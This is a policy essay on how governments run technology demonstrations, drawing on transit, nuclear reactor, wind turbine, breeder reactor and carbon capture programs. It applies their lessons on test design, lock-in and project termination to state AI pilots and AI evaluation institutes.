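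Morgantown has done much better as a transit system than its early critics expected. It carries about 12,000 passengers a day during the school year, and its operators report that it has recently been available for close to 99% of its scheduled hours. RAND and the Charpie task force classed it as a failure within three years of its opening, although the task force acknowledged that it had begun to work and riders liked it. They also concluded that it would not spread, and they were right. Only a handful of similar systems exist, and Morgantown Magazine reports that Morgantown's is still the longest.

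The site is probably part of the reason. A campus in a hilly college town is so unusual that its results would have meant little to city planners even if everything had worked. The Office of Technology Assessment contrasts it with the express bus lanes on the Shirley Highway, outside Washington, a project that used ordinary buses and counted their riders. Other cities with similar commuter routes copied it.

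The Congressional Research Service partly defends the political deadline. Some observers estimated that perfect management might have saved about $10 million of the $64.3 million, and the agency's less hurried projects had achieved no more. Without the urgency, the program might have lacked the momentum to build anything. Planners also learned from Morgantown that automated transit costs much more than they had assumed, perhaps $10 to $13 per pound of vehicle instead of about $1. But they could probably have learned that from a test track, and the project produced little useful information about how closely the cars could follow one another or whether people would choose them over driving.

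### Questions that a demonstration cannot settle

Early reactor projects exposed the insurance problem that led to the Price-Anderson Act, and once Congress had passed the act, further demonstrations helped to spread nuclear power. But the act's limit on damages was a political decision about who should bear the cost of a very large accident, and Congress could not have settled that question from reactors' operating records.

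Disagreements about values can also limit what a demonstration settles. If a government builds a synthetic fuel plant to find out how much it pollutes, the results will be of limited use in the argument between the plant's backers and environmental groups unless both sides agree beforehand on which pollutants to measure and how. Opponents may also object to the trial itself because they suspect that the government has already made up its mind. A sponsor can reduce this suspicion by asking critics what they would want to measure, but some will still object to the technology for reasons that no measurement can address.

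Public AI testbeds will have the same limits. A trial can measure how often an AI system makes mistakes on medical claims, but it cannot settle whether patients should have a right to a human decision or who should pay when the system is wrong.

### The case for combining the two aims

Testing and promoting a technology in the same project has several advantages. Using one site costs less than using two. At Morgantown, officials reasoned that moving a finished system from a test track to a real town would add to the bill, and that a campus offered real passengers in fairly controlled conditions. Some problems appear only in real use. Visible projects also attract political support that an obscure experiment may never get.

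The two aims conflict in practice, because a manager can hardly be skeptical about a technology while reassuring people about it. Follow Through, a federal education program, tried to both test and promote, and did neither well. Its supporters wanted to continue extra help for poor children after preschool, and skeptics doubted that this would work, so they agreed to try several versions and compare them. The supporters were in a hurry, and most versions started before anyone had finished designing them. The officials running the program rejected the kind of experimental design that could have shown which version was best.

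The more promising approach is to test a technology first and promote it afterward. The Maritime Administration's shipbuilding program developed and tested each new tool or method, such as a welding technique, before holding a formal demonstration in a shipyard for invited engineers from the whole industry. Most of the projects were small and practical, so the approach may be harder to follow with a reactor or a transit system. It should suit AI software fairly well, because an agency can test a system in one office without building anything it would later have to demolish.

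### State AI pilots and European test facilities

ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants governments to adopt AI faster, is urging American states to move quickly from testing to use. Its commentary *States Should Move AI Pilot Programs from Siloed Tests to Statewide Deployment* (2026) reports that about 90% of state technology offices have started AI pilots, but that some states struggle to track the outcomes or to expand pilots beyond a single agency. It recommends clear metrics, shared standards and central bodies that can take a tool from a trial to statewide use.

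Better metrics would help whether a state aims to test a tool or promote it. But ITIF mostly treats a pilot that does not lead to deployment as a wasted effort, which makes sense only if the tool deserves to spread. It presents five states as models, largely because of their laws, oversight councils and numbers of pilots, such as Connecticut's 20. It gives no outcome figures for those pilots and mentions no tool that a state dropped after testing. A few dropped tools would be reassuring evidence that the tests affected decisions.

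State AI pilots do not all need the same treatment. Connecticut has tried Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant already on the market, so the state mainly needs to know whether it is worth the price. In Utah, the company Doctronic uses AI to help patients with chronic conditions renew their prescriptions under the state's regulatory sandbox. A mistake there could injure someone, and Utah wants to base future rules on the data. This makes the pilot a policy-formulating demonstration, which needs careful control more than speed. Testing periods also vary widely, from 60-day cycles in North Carolina to as long as 36 months for developers in Texas.

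The European Union's testing and experimentation facilities are designed both to test products and to help companies bring them to market. This is convenient for a small firm that needs a realistic place to try out a robot. It also gives the staff a reason to hope for good results, especially if their funders judge them by how many products reach customers. The facilities would be easier to trust if they gave each company a test report before deciding whether to help with marketing.

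### Turning a pilot into a question

The Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress eight questions to ask about any proposed demonstration:

1. Do the people involved agree on the goals? Deciding how to evaluate the results is a good way to find out.
2. Will the project produce the information that its audience needs?
3. If the aim is to spread a technology, are the organizations that matter taking part? City staff in Scottsdale, Arizona, designed their mechanical garbage truck without a truck manufacturer, and then nobody could find a company to sell it.
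4. Can other places reproduce the results?
5. Is the technology well in hand?
6. Is there enough time, and enough freedom to change course?
7. Are the participants committed to the project, or did they just want the money?
8. Does the design make use of what earlier demonstrations taught?

A typical instruction, such as "Pilot an AI agent in a benefits office," doesn't specify what decision the pilot should inform, who will make it, by when, or what the alternatives are. Suppose a state has 40 benefits offices and a backlog of renewal forms. The agent would read each family's documents and draft a decision for a caseworker to sign. The head of the benefits agency has to decide by next June whether to buy the agent, hire more caseworkers, or simplify the form.

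The trial should test whether caseworkers who use the agent finish renewals faster than those who do not, without wrongly cutting off more families. Suppose a renewal now takes 30 days on average and offices wrongly cut off 4 of every 100 families who qualify. Before the trial starts, the agency should write down what it will do in response to each likely result.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| At least a week faster, with no more than 4 in 100 wrongly cut off | Extend the agent to ten more offices |
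| At least a week faster, but with more families wrongly cut off | Use the agent only to collect and sort documents |
| More mistakes for one group, such as families with irregular pay | Leave that group's cases to caseworkers and repeat the trial |
| Less than a week faster | Stop, and spend the money on staff or a simpler form |
| Too few cases to tell | Continue the trial and buy nothing yet |

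If the agency would buy the AI agent regardless of the test result, it should call the project a rollout and spend the evaluation money on training.

The agency also has to check that the agent works reliably before it handles live cases. It can run the agent on closed renewals that experienced reviewers have rechecked, since some of the original decisions will have been wrong. The trial needs to last long enough for mistakes to be found. If families have 90 days to appeal, a 60-day trial would end before many of the wrong decisions were found.

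The income maintenance experiments of the late 1960s and 1970s, which tested cash payments to poor families, are a useful precedent for choosing what to measure. Their sponsors expected Congress to worry mainly about whether people would stop working, and designed the experiments around that. Eight years later, Congress was more concerned with how benefits would vary between groups and regions, perhaps partly because the findings had eased the original worry. The New Jersey experiment also showed that a program's cost depended heavily on how and how often officials assessed a family's income, which early planners had barely considered. The benefits agency should therefore ask legislators, caseworkers and groups that represent claimants what they would want to know, and keep records detailed enough to answer questions that arise later.

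The governor can wait for the results before holding a press conference. If the results are good, the trial office can become an example for the managers of the other 39 offices, who will want to know what the agent cost to run and how often it broke down. The trial office should record both from the first day.

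## Choosing how many designs to test and at what scale

A sponsor that has decided to run a test must also choose how many competing designs to include and how large to build them. A publicly funded demonstration plant gives its design an advantage over rivals that nobody builds, because engineers learn from building the plant, suppliers tool up for it and operators train on it. A trial can therefore determine which design succeeds before anyone has compared the candidates.

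### How lock-in happens

Some technologies get more expensive as they spread. Hydropower does, because builders use the best dam sites first. Many others improve with use, because engineers learn something from each installation that makes the next one cheaper or more reliable. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models competition between two technologies of this kind. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each chooses the technology that is worth more to them at that moment. Half of the buyers naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other.

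The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a numerical example in *Path Dependence*. Each technology is worth 10 to the buyers who prefer it and 8 to everyone else, and both values rise by 1 for every ten earlier adopters of that technology. Once one technology leads by more than 20 adopters, even buyers who prefer its rival do better by choosing the leader, so every later buyer adds to the lead.

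Someone who knew every buyer's tastes could calculate only each technology's odds of winning, because the outcome depends on which buyers happen to come early. A technology's dominance is therefore weak evidence that it was the best one. Lock-in is not inevitable, because if both technologies stop improving at some point, they can end up sharing the market.

A government demonstration can give one design an early lead. Suppose design A is worth 10 to its first buyer and design B is worth 11. Each A unit installed adds 1 to A's value for later buyers, and each B unit installed adds 2 to B's.

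| Units of that design already installed | Value of A to the next buyer | Value of B to the next buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 | 11 | 13 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 |
| 5 | 15 | 21 |
| 9 | 19 | 29 |

Without government help, the first buyer picks B, and so does everyone after. If the government first installs two units of A as a demonstration, the next buyer picks A, which is now worth 12, over the untried B, which is still worth 11. That purchase raises A to 13, so the following buyer picks A as well. After nine installations A is worth 19, whereas B would have been worth 29. This happens even though each buyer chose the design that was worth more at the time, and even if the demonstration went perfectly.

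The cost of correcting the outcome grows quickly. Just after the demonstration, the government could pay a single buyer slightly more than 1 to choose B. That sale would raise B to 13, and later buyers would choose it without a subsidy. After nine units of A, the government would have to pay the next four buyers more than 8, 6, 4 and 2 respectively, or over 20 in total, just to bring the designs level. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo lock-in.

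Including B in the original demonstration would have been cheaper. With two units of A and one of B in place, the next buyer compares 12 with 13 and picks B.

### Whether the better design can recover

Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) argue in *Path Dependence* that harmful lock-in is much rarer than this arithmetic suggests. The owner of the better design has a strong incentive to sell early units at a loss and recover the money later. Buyers can also look ahead. Anyone who could see the whole table and expected many others to buy would choose B from the start.

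Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish outcomes that people regret in hindsight from those that somebody could feasibly have avoided at the time. They count only the avoidable kind as failures, and they found no proven case in private markets. The most famous supposed example is the QWERTY keyboard, which many writers have called inferior to a layout that August Dvorak introduced in the 1930s. Liebowitz and Margolis traced most of the evidence for Dvorak's layout to his own writings, and found that he had supervised a much-cited Navy study.

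Puffert accepts much of this but replies that early buyers do not know the figures in the table. They may believe that A will stay ahead, and a market can settle on it before anyone knows how good B could become. He also offers a stronger example than the keyboard: British railways kept using small, antiquated coal wagons until after the Second World War, although by one estimate larger ones would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Collieries owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most were replaced. Another economist has defended the small wagons as suited to small deliveries.

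Publicly funded trials have fewer of these protections than markets do. The better design may exist only in a laboratory, with no owner rich enough to subsidize it. Liebowitz and Margolis are less confident about choices outside markets, where nobody can profit from offering a better solution. A sponsor that pays for only one design also gives that design the kind of subsidy that Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a better design to offer.

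### Light-water reactors

The US Navy's submarine program produced the first pressurized-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons. The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency then in charge of nuclear power, assigned the same naval group to build a civilian plant. That plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began operating in 1957.

Meanwhile, in 1955, the commission had opened the Power Demonstration Reactor Program, which invited utilities to propose plants and offered them help with research and fuel. The program included more than one design. *Program on Technology Innovation* (2016), a study for EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, lists several light-water plants in the program, along with the sodium-cooled Fermi and Hallam reactors. The table uses the study's classification and includes reactors built outside the program.

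| Design | Small demonstrations | Large demonstrations | Commercial plants in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurized water (light water) | Shippingport | Yankee Rowe, Indian Point, Haddam Neck, San Onofre | Yes |
| Boiling water (light water) | Several, including Elk River and Big Rock Point | Dresden | Yes |
| Sodium-cooled fast reactor | EBR-II, Fermi | Clinch River, planned but never finished | No |
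| Sodium-cooled, with graphite | Hallam | None | No |
| High-temperature gas | Peach Bottom | Fort St. Vrain | No |
| Molten salt | None (test reactors only) | None | No |

The alternatives to light-water reactors were each tried once or twice, and some of those trials went badly. The Hallam reactor in Nebraska shut down in 1964 with damage inside its core, and some of the Fermi reactor's fuel melted in 1966. When a light-water plant had a fault, engineers building others like it could use the lesson.

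*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) argues that the dominance of light water reactors is a case of lock-in. On Cowan's account, the US government hurried light water into civilian use because demonstrating a peaceful use of atomic energy during the Cold War had more political value than finding the most efficient design. Engineers then knew light water best, so it became the sensible choice for each new buyer. Cowan thinks other designs might have been better with as much development.

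One objection is that light water's rivals also had substantial support. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* quotes Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian's history of the industry, which describes a 15-year effort by Britain and France to make gas-cooled graphite reactors the world's standard. France made its last export sale of the type, to Spain, in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered it. Gas-cooled reactors had seemed poised to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, so an early lead in civilian plants was evidently not enough to make a design dominant.

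Cowan's defenders can answer that naval reactors also counted as experience. American manufacturers also sold aggressively. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse offered light-water plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a good design to subsidize it early in this way, but a firm with enough money can do the same for a poor one.

It is also hard to show that light water was the worse choice. Heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium, so a country that builds them needs no enrichment plant. But Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* explains that they need large quantities of heavy water, which is expensive and difficult to make. The United States already had enrichment plants from its weapons program, so light water suited it better than it suited Canada.

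Canada sustained its heavy-water reactor design by building a small demonstration reactor, then a larger one at Douglas Point, and then commercial units at Pickering. By the end of 1975, the design was the only serious competitor to light-water reactors left on the world market. A determined public sponsor can therefore keep an alternative going, but doing so takes a national program.

Cowan's claim that early experience helped light-water reactors is well supported. It is much less certain whether a better design lost, because the evidence would have to come from a large fleet of the losing reactors, which nobody built. Engineers also have thousands of reactor-years of experience with how light-water plants fail and very little with most of the alternatives, so even a careful safety comparison today would rely heavily on calculation.

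### Large and small wind turbines

After the 1973 oil embargo, the American and German governments hired large engineering firms to build giant wind turbines, while in Denmark carpenters, machinists and farm equipment makers built small ones. *An overview of the history of wind turbine development* (Gipe and Möllerström, 2022) collects the sizes and running hours of the main machines.

| Turbine | Year | Rotor diameter | Power | Running hours | Outcome |
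|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD-0A, New Mexico | 1977 | 38 m | 200 kW | 13,045 | Removed in 1982 |
| MOD-1, North Carolina | 1979 | 61 m | 2,000 kW | None on record | Scrapped after noise complaints |
| MOD-2, California | 1982 | 91 m | 2,500 kW | 8,658 | Demolished with explosives |
| MOD-5b, Hawaii | 1987 | 98 m | 3,200 kW | 20,561 | 70% of projected output after four years |
| Growian, Germany | 1983 | 100 m | 3,000 kW | 420 | Dismantled in 1987 |
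| Nibe B, Denmark | 1980 | 40 m | 630 kW | 29,400 | Ran more or less successfully |
| Tvind, Denmark | 1978 | 54 m | 1,000 kW | 103,000 | Still running in 2021 |
| Vestas V15 and its predecessor, Denmark | 1980–81 | 15 m | 55 kW | Not totaled | Thousands sold, including later variants |

NASA ran the MOD wind turbine program for the Department of Energy. It went from 200-kilowatt to 2,000-kilowatt turbines in about two years, expecting the larger machines to produce cheaper power. But each large turbine needed costly special parts and special repair equipment, and breakdowns lasted a long time. A California utility's MOD-2 was available only 37% of the time, compared with more than 98% for a good commercial turbine.

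Engineers had already noticed noise on the smaller, original MOD-0, whose blades passed through the disturbed air behind the tower. The MOD-1 had the same layout, and its low-frequency noise disturbed people in the valleys below. Building in steps helps only if the builders use what they learn from one machine to change the next.

Germany attempted a bigger increase in scale with its Growian turbine, whose rating was about 55 times that of the largest turbines in series production, according to Seifried and Witzel in *Wind Power*. Ulrich Hütter, a veteran designer whom the research ministry had called out of retirement, had recommended an 80-meter rotor and a 1-megawatt generator. The contractor built a 100-meter rotor and a 3-megawatt generator, and the planned tower was too tall for any existing crane. Although Growian cost nearly twice its estimate and ran for less than 18 days in total,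 the people involved called it a success.

Growian's lessons were mainly about design mistakes and the risks of relying on huge single turbines. Technik Museum Sinsheim's *Growian wind turbine blade* notes that the project's few other findings were of little use to turbine builders. In 1987, the year Growian came down, Germany's first wind farm opened on the same site. Wind Works' *Growian I and II* reports that the farm had 30 turbines with a combined capacity of one megawatt.

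The Danish builders had failures too, but they recovered from them. Christian Riisager, a carpenter, was selling 22-kilowatt turbines by 1976. In the fall of 1978, two other small turbines spun out of control and destroyed themselves. Their blade maker, Erik Grove-Nielsen, stopped production and worked with two turbine builders on a brake. By that winter he was supplying blades whose tips turned sideways to slow the rotor when it went too fast. Manufacturers then moved from 22 to 30 to 55 kilowatts, a factor of two and a half overall.

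Engineers at Denmark's Risø national laboratory helped the students and teachers who built the big wind turbine at the Tvind school, and the laboratory's test station independently examined commercial machines. Danish buyers could claim a government subsidy only for types that Risø had approved. One test program for a Vestas turbine in the late 1980s covered its mechanical and air brakes, power output, structural loads and the quality of its electricity. Small manufacturers could therefore try different designs while buyers relied on the same measurements for all of them.

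Gipe and Möllerström favor the Danish approach, but their account needs some qualification. Subsidies, rather than small steps, created the market. California's drew in more than 4,600 Danish turbines during the 1980s, and many Danish manufacturers went bankrupt when that market collapsed in 1986. Large machines could also succeed, as the one at Tvind did. Its builders derated it from 2 megawatts to 1 for safety, and it has outlasted all the large turbines from the official programs, though it needed a new rotor after a blade failed in 1993.

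Small size did not guarantee safety either. Terry Mehrkam, a Pennsylvania builder, built 12-meter turbines without overspeed protection and kept the design after several serious incidents. He died trying to stop a runaway machine. The Danes had made the same mistake, but they corrected it within months.

### What each choice costs

Testing a second design roughly doubles the number of teams, sites and test plans, and leaves fewer units of each design for engineers to learn from. Arthur warns that exploring many unknown paths has drawbacks just as obvious as those of being stuck with a poor one. Variety also costs more the longer it lasts, especially for things that have to connect. North America had six widely used railway gauges by the 1870s, and Australia still has three. Spain has kept its own gauge partly because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

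Variety is therefore most useful early, and two or three designs may be enough. They should differ in ways that could affect safety. For example, testing two pressurized-water reactors from different manufacturers would provide little evidence about whether gas cooling is safer.

Nemet and colleagues recommend many demonstrations of increasing size, and the history of wind power supports this, although building in steps takes time and the early plants may be too small to pay for themselves. No fixed ratio between one size and the next will suit every technology. A practical rule is to compare each proposed size with the largest unit that has already run reliably, and to leave enough time between units for the results to change the next design. Learning from failure is also expensive with big machines. Peter Karnøe, a Danish researcher who studies how technologies develop, thinks the trial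 and error that served the early wind industry would no longer work as well at today's sizes.

The hardest choice is when to drop designs. In another of Arthur's examples, one technology starts out worth 10 and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while its rival starts at 4 but gains 3. With 20 adopters each, the first is worth 12 and the rival 10, so a sponsor that keeps the current leader would drop the rival. With 100 adopters each, the first would be worth 20 and the rival 34. A sponsor should therefore compare how fast the designs are improving as well as how good they are now, though improvement can slow down.

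Acting early costs a sponsor little, but the sponsor also knows least then. Robin Cowan's thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, simulated how the speed of learning affects this problem. In the simulations, stronger learning effects made the market settle on one technology sooner and made it more likely to settle on the worse one. Sponsors in fast-moving fields therefore have less time to keep their options open than sponsors of power plants do.

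One compromise is to put most of the money into the leading design and keep the runner-up running at small scale until both have produced results on the main question. If that question is safety, the results should include how each design fails, because cost figures will come in first and sponsors will tend to choose based on them. The sponsor should also decide in advance when and on what grounds to narrow to one design. American regulators backed one radio standard for connected vehicles for about two decades before turning to another, by which time many agencies had bought equipment for the first.

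### Lock-in to AI tests

A public AI testbed has little influence over which models spread, because developers decide what to build and users decide what to use. But it does choose how to test models, and test methods also have increasing returns. A benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) becomes more useful with every model tested on it, because each new score can be compared with more old ones. A new benchmark, even a better one, starts with no earlier scores for comparison.

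Replacing an AI benchmark can be harder than replacing a wind turbine test. Risø could retest an old turbine, but an AI institute may be unable to run last year's models on a new test because their developers have withdrawn them. DualChem's first round, for example, covered about 30 models, and anyone who proposes a better chemistry test will have to rebuild that comparison from whichever models remain available.

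If buyers and journalists look at one benchmark score, developers have a reason to train their models on similar tasks, and the score can rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose a model goes from 50% to 80% on a well-known test but only from 50% to 60% on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Most of the gain on the well-known test then comes from preparation for that test. An institute can estimate this effect only if it keeps writing new questions, so it has to pay for a second test even while the first still seems reliable.

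Shared software creates a different risk, though the institutes that share Inspect, the British testing tool, benefit greatly from it. A small institute can start testing without building its own system, and when one user finds a fault, everyone can use the fix. Grove-Nielsen's blades brought similar benefits to the Danish wind industry. By 1981, about 20 manufacturers in four countries were using his design, which let small firms start quickly.

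They also shared its weaknesses. Storms broke some of his longer blades in the winter of 1980–81, after which Vestas began making its own. A scoring error in evaluation software may be harder to see than a broken blade, and the same wrong answer from several institutes may even look like confirmation. One institute could reduce this risk by repeating a few important tests with code written by a separate team.

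If an institute builds all its tests around the interfaces of three or four large developers, its staff get good at measuring what those interfaces allow. These interfaces typically accept and return text, but do not let testers examine a model's internal activity or retrain it to see whether its safeguards hold. The institute may then do little to develop methods that need a model's weights, even though it could use them on open-weight models. A smaller developer's model may also score badly only because the testing software was set up for another company's product.

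This resembles the reactor case, where the Navy's needs shaped the technology that civilian buyers later adopted. The problem is less serious here because rewriting software costs far less than replacing a fleet of reactors. But switching will get more expensive as institutes train staff, publish results and write agreements around the same few interfaces.

Institutes still benefit from using common methods. If Britain and Japan test the same model with different tasks, numbers of attempts and scoring rules, a gap between their results may reflect the methods rather than the model. Common methods also let a small institute check a large one's work. Leaving standards until everyone has built something different can be costly, as the railway gauges show.

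Institutes can standardize some parts of testing and still let the tasks vary and improve. Risø measured brakes, loads and output on machines of different designs. AI institutes could similarly agree on what to record for any test, such as the exact model version, the number of attempts, the tools the model had and the scoring rules. They could also agree on a common task format, so that a task written for one testing tool runs in another.

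An institute that has the budget to run ten tests on each new model might choose six that other institutes also use and two that its own staff recently wrote. The other two could be a repeat of a common test with different software and, where the model's weights are available, a test that uses them. If a new test proved better than one of the common six, the institute would run both on every model for a year before dropping the old one, so that readers could connect the old scores to the new ones.

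## Funding a program so that it can be stopped

A sponsor that tests several designs eventually has to drop some, but governments have often kept paying for projects long after the case for them collapsed. The economists Cohen and Noll tried to explain why in *The Technology Pork Barrel*. "Pork barrel" is American slang for public spending that politicians steer to their own voters.

### Why weak projects survive

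The book covers six federal programs: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. In *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, an interview with Anne Michaud, Cohen said that only the satellites had proved worthwhile in cost-benefit terms, though solar cells were a technical success. A government can reasonably pay to find out that an idea won't work. Cohen considered the other four programs failures because officials found this out and did not change course, not because the programs lost money.

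Research takes years but politicians want quick results, so agencies rush to build before the small-scale work is done. Cohen thought the United States had probably moved too fast into both light-water reactors and the shuttle.

A large program is harder to stop. Scientists who run small projects can lose their funding in any budget, so they have a reason to make a project "big enough that it becomes a monster in its own ...". ITIF's *More and Better* (2020) notes in its summary of the book that proposers also have a reason to quote a low price at first and raise it later.

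Once a big project has contractors all over the country, ending it would eliminate jobs in the places many members of Congress represent, while continuing it costs each taxpayer very little. Agencies also tend to cover overruns by cutting related research. NASA, for example, cut space science to cover overruns on the shuttle.

Political support can also vanish for reasons unrelated to results. When the price of oil fell, Cohen said, politicians lost interest in alternative energy and "funding dropped like a rock".

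The six programs are a small sample, and the authors chose them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes their judgment that the synthetic fuel program's goals "were unattainable from the start", but other fossil fuel research did much better. Federal money helped pay for the first massive hydraulic fracturing of shale in 1977 and a multistage horizontal fracture in 1986. The shale industry took off only years later, but shale now supplies most American natural gas. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which wants more demonstrations, calls shale an exception in a disappointing history.

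### The Clinch River Breeder Reactor

A breeder reactor makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, by turning a common form of uranium into plutonium. Around 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have 1,000 reactors by 2000 and to run short of affordable uranium. The country ended up with 103 reactors. Congress authorized a demonstration breeder in 1970, and the commission chose a site on the Clinch River in Tennessee.

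President Nixon seems to have had doubts about the breeder reactor from the start. In *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor*, Sokolski (2019) recounts a 1971 White House meeting as a Nixon adviser remembered it. Nixon asked the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, whether the breeder was another supersonic airliner, which Congress was about to reject as a money-loser. Seaborg said it certainly was not, and Nixon replied that they were going ahead anyway. Sokolski is not a neutral source, since he campaigned against the reactor at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and then while working for a senator.

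Electric utilities pledged $257 million plus interest, and that sum never changed.

| Year of estimate | Estimated cost | Utilities' pledge as a share, without interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | $400 million | 64% |
| 1972 | $699 million | 37% |
| 1974 | $1.7 billion | 15% |
| 1977 | $2.2 billion | 12% |
| 1983 | $4 billion | 6% |

The contract for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor made the government responsible for every cost increase. In 1977 the House voted on an amendment to make industry pay at least half of any overrun once the cost passed $2.5 billion, according to *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor II* (1977), a voting record from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group. Six years later the government was still liable for all overruns, and GAO's *Analysis of Studies on Alternative Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983) put the federal share at about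 $3.7 billion of the project's $4 billion cost.

GAO (1982) found that even the official estimate included only $10 million for plutonium worth between $143 million and $1.2 billion. The Energy Department planned to borrow the plutonium from the weapons program. The estimate also assumed that the plant would soon run at 75% of capacity, although existing American reactors averaged about 60%.

President Carter tried to end the Clinch River breeder reactor project in April 1977, mainly because plutonium can be used in bombs. Congress voted $80 million for it, and Carter vetoed the bill. He wrote in his veto message that the finished plant would be "technically obsolete and economically unsound" (U.S. Senate, 1977). But the bill also covered other energy programs, so the veto held up new work on electric vehicles and synthetic fuels, as Nuclear News complained in an article reprinted in ANS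 Nuclear Cafe's *Clinch River in the Spotlight* (2022).

The veto did not stop the Clinch River project. According to *Breeder Politics*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, senators obtained a GAO opinion that leaving the project out of the budget conflicted with its original authorization, so ending it would require a separate law. The project got $150 million for 1978, almost twice what Congress had voted.

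President Reagan then backed the reactor, and the votes got closer:

- In May 1981 the House science committee voted 22 to 18 against further money, as The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel kills funds for US breeder reactor* reported.
- Later that year, the Senate blocked a proposal to halve the reactor's funds by 48 to 46, according to League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1981).
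- In December 1982 the Senate kept the project alive by 49 to 48, a vote that the League of Conservation Voters also recorded. The final bill included money for engineering and site preparation but not for construction.

The estimated cost of ending the Clinch breeder reactor project rose while Congress argued over it. GAO's *Termination Cost of the Clinch Breeder Reactor Plant Project* (1981) cites the agency's 1979 estimate that termination would cost the government between $152 million and $350 million. By 1981 the Energy Department's range was $248 million to $422 million, and GAO warned that utilities might also sue.

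In 1983 the utilities' organization proposed rescuing the Clinch River reactor with $825 million in new private money. The Congressional Budget Office's *Comparative Analysis of Alternative Financing Plans for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983) found that the government would guarantee the investors' money and a minimum return, and would still pay for all cost overruns. The plan would improve the federal budget by $666 million through 1990 but worsen it by $2.6 billion over the following 30 years. In present value, it would cost the government $248 million more than paying for the reactor directly.

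On October 26, 1983, the Senate rejected the plan by 56 to 40, and the project ended. The government and utilities had spent about $1.7 billion without building a reactor.

Sokolski credits several causes besides the budget analysis. One was that the Heritage Foundation had switched sides, partly because its staff disliked Howard Baker, the Senate majority leader, and the reactor was in his home state. Another was a safety test in 1982, when the Energy Department filmed molten sodium, the reactor's coolant, touching the kind of concrete that would surround it, and the concrete exploded. A Senate aide told Sokolski that several senators changed their votes after hearing of the film. The account is secondhand, but it suggests that a test result helped to end the project.

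Cohen thought officials should have gone back to small-scale research by 1975, when it was clear that electricity demand was growing more slowly and uranium was not scarce. Instead, the reactor's rising cost led them to cut the research.

### What a private share tells the sponsor

RAND's cases suggested that a firm's willingness to share a project's cost is a useful sign, because the firm usually knows the market better than the government does.

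A sponsor learns much less from a firm's contribution if the amount is fixed. Suppose a plant is expected to cost $100 million and a firm agrees to pay half. If the cost rises to $400 million, a firm that promised $50 million pays an eighth of the total and loses nothing more by continuing. A firm that promised 50% owes $200 million and has a strong reason to ask whether the plant is still worth building. By 1983, a half share of Clinch River would have cost the utilities $2 billion. The sponsor learns almost nothing from a guaranteed investment, like the one in the rescue plan, because investors get their money back even if the plant fails.

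The right private share of the cost is harder to settle. Hart found that private shares in federal energy projects clustered around arbitrary levels set by Congress, and recommended letting them vary with risk. A firm may reasonably refuse to pay half the cost of a project that has a one-in-five chance of working.

Partners who contribute money also expect some influence over the project. At Clinch River, a corporation represented the utilities in the project's management. This can improve a demonstration, because future users know what they need to find out. In a safety test, however, a contributor may want to influence what the testers measure, when they stop and who sees the results. Hart also notes that a firm has less reason to invest if its rivals will get the same information, so a sponsor that wants to publish everything should expect to pay a larger share.

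An AI developer is more likely to contribute free access, computing credits or engineers' time than cash. If half of a testbed's planned runs depend on one developer's credits, the developer could cut the test short by letting the credits expire, without objecting to a result. The testbed could avoid this by paying for access itself, or by accepting only credits that cover the whole test and cannot be withdrawn.

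### Carbon capture after 2009

In 2009 the Department of Energy began a new round of large demonstrations, many with money from that year's economic stimulus law. Some were carbon capture plants, which separate carbon dioxide from exhaust gases and store it underground. GAO's *Carbon Capture and Storage* (2021) reviewed the 11 carbon capture projects the department selected. The department spent about $1.1 billion on them.

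| | Coal power projects | Industrial projects |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 8 | 3 |
| Federal spending | $684 million | $438 million |
| Built | 1, which stopped in 2020 | 2, both still running in 2021 |
| Partner's minimum share | 50% of each phase, in the program that covered six of the eight | 20% overall, with a target of 50% for commercial-scale plants |
| Federal commitment | Full commitment at selection | Limited money for early design, then a second application |

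GAO blamed most of the coal failures on the market. Natural gas had become cheap, and nobody knew whether companies would have to pay for their carbon emissions. The industrial projects may have done better because of market conditions too, so their record is weak evidence that a second application helps.

The coal projects already had stage gates, points at which a project must show progress before it gets more money. The department divided each project into definition, design, construction and operation phases, and set a spending target for each. But senior leaders told staff to keep supporting projects that had missed their milestones. The department spent almost $472 million defining and designing four facilities that were never built, nearly $300 million more than it had planned for those phases.

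Partners sometimes left before the losses grew. Two of the coal projects withdrew before receiving any federal money, and American Electric Power withdrew during the definition phase, after the department had spent about $17 million.

The stimulus law's spending deadline was one reason the department negotiated the coal agreements in under three months, when such talks can take up to a year. But the deadline also helped to end the projects. According to department records, officials might have continued some of them if Congress had extended it.

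Hart, whose study of 53 projects from 2009 to 2011 included some of these plants, was more positive. Hart thought the department had become more willing to end weak projects than Cohen and Noll's history would suggest, and approved of the stimulus law's end date and of funding that Congress did not have to renew every year. Hart and GAO largely agree on the facts. Ending four projects after spending $472 million was slow by the department's own rules but quick compared with Clinch River.

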